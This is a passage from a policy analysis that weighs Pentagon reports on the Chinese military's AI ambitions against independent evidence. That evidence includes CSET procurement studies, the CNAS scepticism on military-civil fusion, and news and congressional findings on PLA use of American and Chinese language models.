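| Capability credited to the PLA | Early use of big-data analysis; access to commercial AI and robots | Experiments with AI; some deliveries from industry; modest AI in the systems on show |
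| Obstacles named | Shrinking access to Western technology; foreign chipmaking tools and software; too few people with language skills | Too few advanced accelerators; unfinished doctrine; heavy reliance on human operators |

The Chinese military's goals for AI changed least across the reports. The 2023 summary already describes both intelligentized warfare and the plan to use AI to find US vulnerabilities. The reports became more specific about capability, mainly because the Pentagon could judge the exhibits at Zhuhai, and their assessment was less flattering than their description of China's ambitions.

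The Pentagon also became more definite about the chip problem. In the 2024 edition, it wrote that limited access to Western technology "may impede" the PLA's progress. A year later, it wrote that a lack of accelerators was holding back China's AI sector. The first statement is about the PLA and the second is about Chinese industry, so they do not show that the PLA itself was in a worse position.

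The 2024 edition describes Chinese researchers as world leaders in natural language processing, the field that includes language models, while the 2025 edition says Chinese language models are behind American ones. The two statements are compatible, because the field also covers translation, speech recognition and much else, and researchers in several countries can be among its leaders. China probably did not fall back between the two editions, and neither statement is evidence that it did.

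Doctrine may hold the PLA back for longer than chips will. The Department of Defense reported that in 2024 the PLA was still developing its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare. The PLA issues doctrine in whole generations. It published one in 1999 and did not begin the next until November 2020, and its leaders have complained that this system does not let them make updates as they learn. With gaps that long, the PLA will find it hard to keep its doctrine current with software that changes every few months.

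## Does independent evidence support the reports' claims?

The Pentagon wrote in its 2025 report that military-civil fusion gives Chinese military research "robust, continuous support" from the country's academic and commercial AI communities. Outsiders can test this claim better than most of the reports' claims because the PLA publishes some of its purchasing records.

Contracts with universities and private companies would show that the support exists. It would count as continuous if the same suppliers returned year after year, and as robust if there were signs that military units depend on what they supply. Crediting fusion would require further evidence, such as companies that entered the defence market through a fusion programme and would otherwise have stayed out. The claim would look weak if the old state arms companies won nearly all the work, or if private firms took one contract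 and left.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used language models again to extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems as well as vision models and autonomous vehicles.

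The notices name 1,560 winners. The CSET team examined the 338 that won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent organisations where it could. It called companies that do not report state ownership "nontraditional vendors".

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with at least two contracts | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Share of disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
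| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The figure of about 410 is inferred from the study's average contract value, and the percentages come from simple division. Many notices omit the price, including 36% of those for research institutions.

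Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts, while state-owned firms received most of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a maker of radars and command systems, won 90, the most of any state-owned firm. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. Its work included a speech-processing and translation system.

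iFlytek Digital also shows how loose the category is. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners after the sale. iFlytek itself helped build state surveillance systems and has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state, so "nontraditional" should not be read as "independent".

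The clearest case of a private company's product reaching the troops is the TB-001 drone, made by Sichuan Tengden, which was founded in 2016. Tengden sold it to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system. But Tengden's founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute, and provincial governments invested in the company, so the sale is a form of military-civil fusion but not an example of a civilian technology firm finding a military customer.

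Nearly half the contracts awarded to research institutions went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons of National Defense, which have worked for the military for decades. Among civilian universities, Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates it "low risk" for defence ties. These are applied projects for a military customer, so they are better evidence of academic support than a cooperation agreement would be.

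It is harder to establish whether suppliers keep working for the PLA. About 1,200 of the 1,560 winners appear only once in two years. That could mean that most suppliers lost interest or failed to win again, but a successful public contract can also lead to invitation-only work that the PLA never announces, so a company that disappears from the notices may have become a more trusted supplier. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study gives 16%, which does not match its own counts). Records for early 2023 are missing, so the full years cannot be compared.

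The award notices give limited support to the word "robust". Those that list a price add up to $535.5 million, a small fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Secret contracts would raise the total, perhaps by a lot, and cheap software can matter more than its price suggests. Still, an award notice only records a purchase. It doesn't show that the product was delivered or that any unit relies on it.

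McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found. Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors were founded from 2015 to 2017, when the party was promoting fusion as a national strategy. But China's whole technology sector was growing quickly in those years, so many of these companies might have been founded without the policy.

The contract data confirm that Chinese companies and universities support military AI work, and suggest that a core group of them does so repeatedly. They don't establish how much the PLA depends on that support or how much of it resulted from military-civil fusion. The Pentagon's sentence is right about the suppliers, but it states the rest more firmly than the public evidence justifies.

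One result is evidence against a different Pentagon judgement, that state-owned arms firms have little incentive to improve. State firms won 63% of the contracts on which they are listed as bidders, and nontraditional vendors won 61%, which suggests real competition. However, each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the true success rates are unknown. The PLA also still shields state firms from rivals when it buys major weapons.

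### What the PLA asks for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied requests for proposals rather than awards. They drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years, and concentrated on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. In one request, the PLA wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others it wanted software to forecast unrest from news and social media, to find US ships and submarines, or to make and detect deepfakes.

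This matches the Pentagon's account of what the PLA wants from AI, and the match is some evidence for that account because the requests come from the PLA itself. Agreement between the Pentagon's reports and the study's background on Chinese doctrine is not independent confirmation, because Probasco and colleagues take part of that background from the reports.

A request is also weak evidence that the PLA has a capability, and sometimes suggests that it doesn't, because armies advertise for things they lack. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system. They think the PLA described sensitive needs so openly to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. If so, it was still looking for new suppliers in 2024, seven years after the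 party founded the fusion commission.

The study is also hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. They chose not to count requests by type, since many were too vague or covered several uses, so the study shows what kinds of AI the PLA sought but not in what proportions.

### The case against treating fusion as achieved

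*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, is the main sceptical account. It appeared four months after the Pentagon's expansive 2020 edition, but its main targets were speeches by Trump administration officials. It describes fusion as "primarily aspirational". It argues that Xi made the policy a national strategy because decades of earlier reform had stalled, and it sees his attention to it as a sign of weakness in the Chinese system.

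The brief cites an estimate by Chinese experts that, as of 2019, only 2% of China's private high-tech firms did defence work, mainly in auxiliary roles, compared with an estimate of less than 1% in 2010. Firms struggled to meet licensing and secrecy requirements, and many could earn more from civilian customers. Foreign investment, including from Hong Kong, disqualified a company from the licences it needed to participate fully.

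CNAS also disputed the claim, made by Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, that Chinese law obliges companies to share technology with the military. It found no statute that requires participation in fusion, and noted that Chinese legislators had spent years on a fusion law without finishing it. The party can still force a company to hand something over, but companies can stall. When a regulator asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, Didi supplied paper printouts. Such coercion may extract a particular invention, but it is a poor way to get thousands of firms to develop complicated technology together.

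The later contract data support much of this. State-owned firms still get the largest contracts, and nontraditional vendors still face high barriers. The data also fit the view that incentives do more than compulsion to draw organisations into military work. CSET counted 3,789 organisations that bid on at least one of the AI contracts, and registered military suppliers can expect subsidies, a better reputation and a chance at more profitable work.

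The data weaken the brief's description of the PLA as "effectively cordoned off" from much of the commercial technology economy. By 2023 and 2024, that description no longer fitted AI procurement, at least for small projects. The contract data cannot show whether the share estimated at 2% has risen, because that estimate refers to all private high-tech firms, whereas CSET counted organisations that bid for or won AI contracts.

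Elsa Kania, a co-author of the 2021 brief, later gave more weight to fusion's potential. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania 2023), she told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States and might be especially effective in fields such as AI and robotics. The two positions are compatible, because a policy can fall well short of its aims and still help the military.

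### Commercial and American models in PLA work

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024. Much of the newer evidence concerns language models, and some of it involves American companies that had not agreed to help.

At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of them. AsiaOne carried the story as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which reports that researchers linked to the PLA widely use distillation, a technique that trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, could not put classified material into outside models. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries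 so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media. Anthropic said it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. The story also describes one team that shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone and another that ran target recognition on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation. Both teams used distillation, but that is an ordinary industry technique, and the story does not identify an American model as the source in either case.

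These papers document research by institutions linked to the military, but they don't show that a combat unit uses the results. They also complicate the Pentagon's emphasis on fusion, because the researchers got access to GPT-3.5 and Claude without help from China's own AI companies.

Chinese models are more prominent in the PLA's purchasing. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify every tender that Jamestown had supplied.

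Two House committees added newer records in a joint report on 20 November 2026. The report is mainly about American businesses, as reflected in the title of its press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two Republican chairmen describe seven months of document requests, closed meetings and classified briefings. An annex covers the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

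IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives the details of the military purchasing records:

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system, able to support work with Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
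| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

The list includes hospital paperwork and hacking practice, so a model's name in a tender is weak evidence of how dangerous the use is. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notices also don't prove that the developers cooperated, because the PLA can download the models. Airbnb told the same investigation that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support without paying a Chinese developer or signing an agreement with one.

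The committees' evidence about Zhipu bears more directly on fusion because it involves contact with a company. People associated with a Cyberspace Force bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but IANS noted that they did not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu would be a useful contact for the bureau. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at about the level of an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

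### Objections from Beijing and Washington

The Chinese government objects that the Pentagon's reports promote a "China threat" narrative, and the objection has some merit. CNAS observed that American officials condemn China for a kind of cooperation that the United States has long practised, and that Chinese experts regard the US system as the most "fused" in the world. The Pentagon also has an interest in describing a formidable rival. Presenting the 2024 edition at a Washington think tank, Assistant Secretary Ely Ratner said it "reaffirms existing assessment and strategy" and then praised the administration's defence budgets (CSIS, *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report*, 2024).

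But the officials spent much of the event on Chinese weaknesses. Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary for China, listed corruption, poor commanders, urban warfare and long-distance logistics. Ratner doubted that China was any closer to being able to invade Taiwan quickly and without unacceptable harm to itself than it had been a couple of years before. He also said that China had refused to discuss its military modernisation, which leaves foreign governments to rely on estimates.

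Those estimates can change for reasons unrelated to China. Chase said his team tries to refine them every year, sometimes by changing its methods. The 2024 edition put China's real defence spending at 40% to 90% above the published budget, while the event's host recalled a range of 30% to 40% from the year before. Reading that difference as a sudden rise in Chinese spending could be badly wrong. The same caution applies when the reports' wording on AI grows stronger from one edition to the next.

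The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, instead criticised the 2025 edition for omitting US sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Pentagon's defenders could reply that Congress asked for a report on China's military, not on American trade policy, and that the edition mainly covers 2024. That answer is only partly convincing, because the edition discusses how Chinese companies stockpile chips and buy them through intermediaries, and legal sales affect the same supply.

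Export controls may also affect the PLA. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking US-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American ones, and concluded that looser controls would help it. In a letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called for strict enforcement of the rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, which requires certification that the chips will not serve military purposes. The letter describes DeepSeek as "now integrated" into PLA systems, which goes further than the procurement notices support. But the notices do point to a gap in the rule, because a Chinese company could buy H200s for civilian work, comply with the certification, and publish a model that the PLA then downloads.
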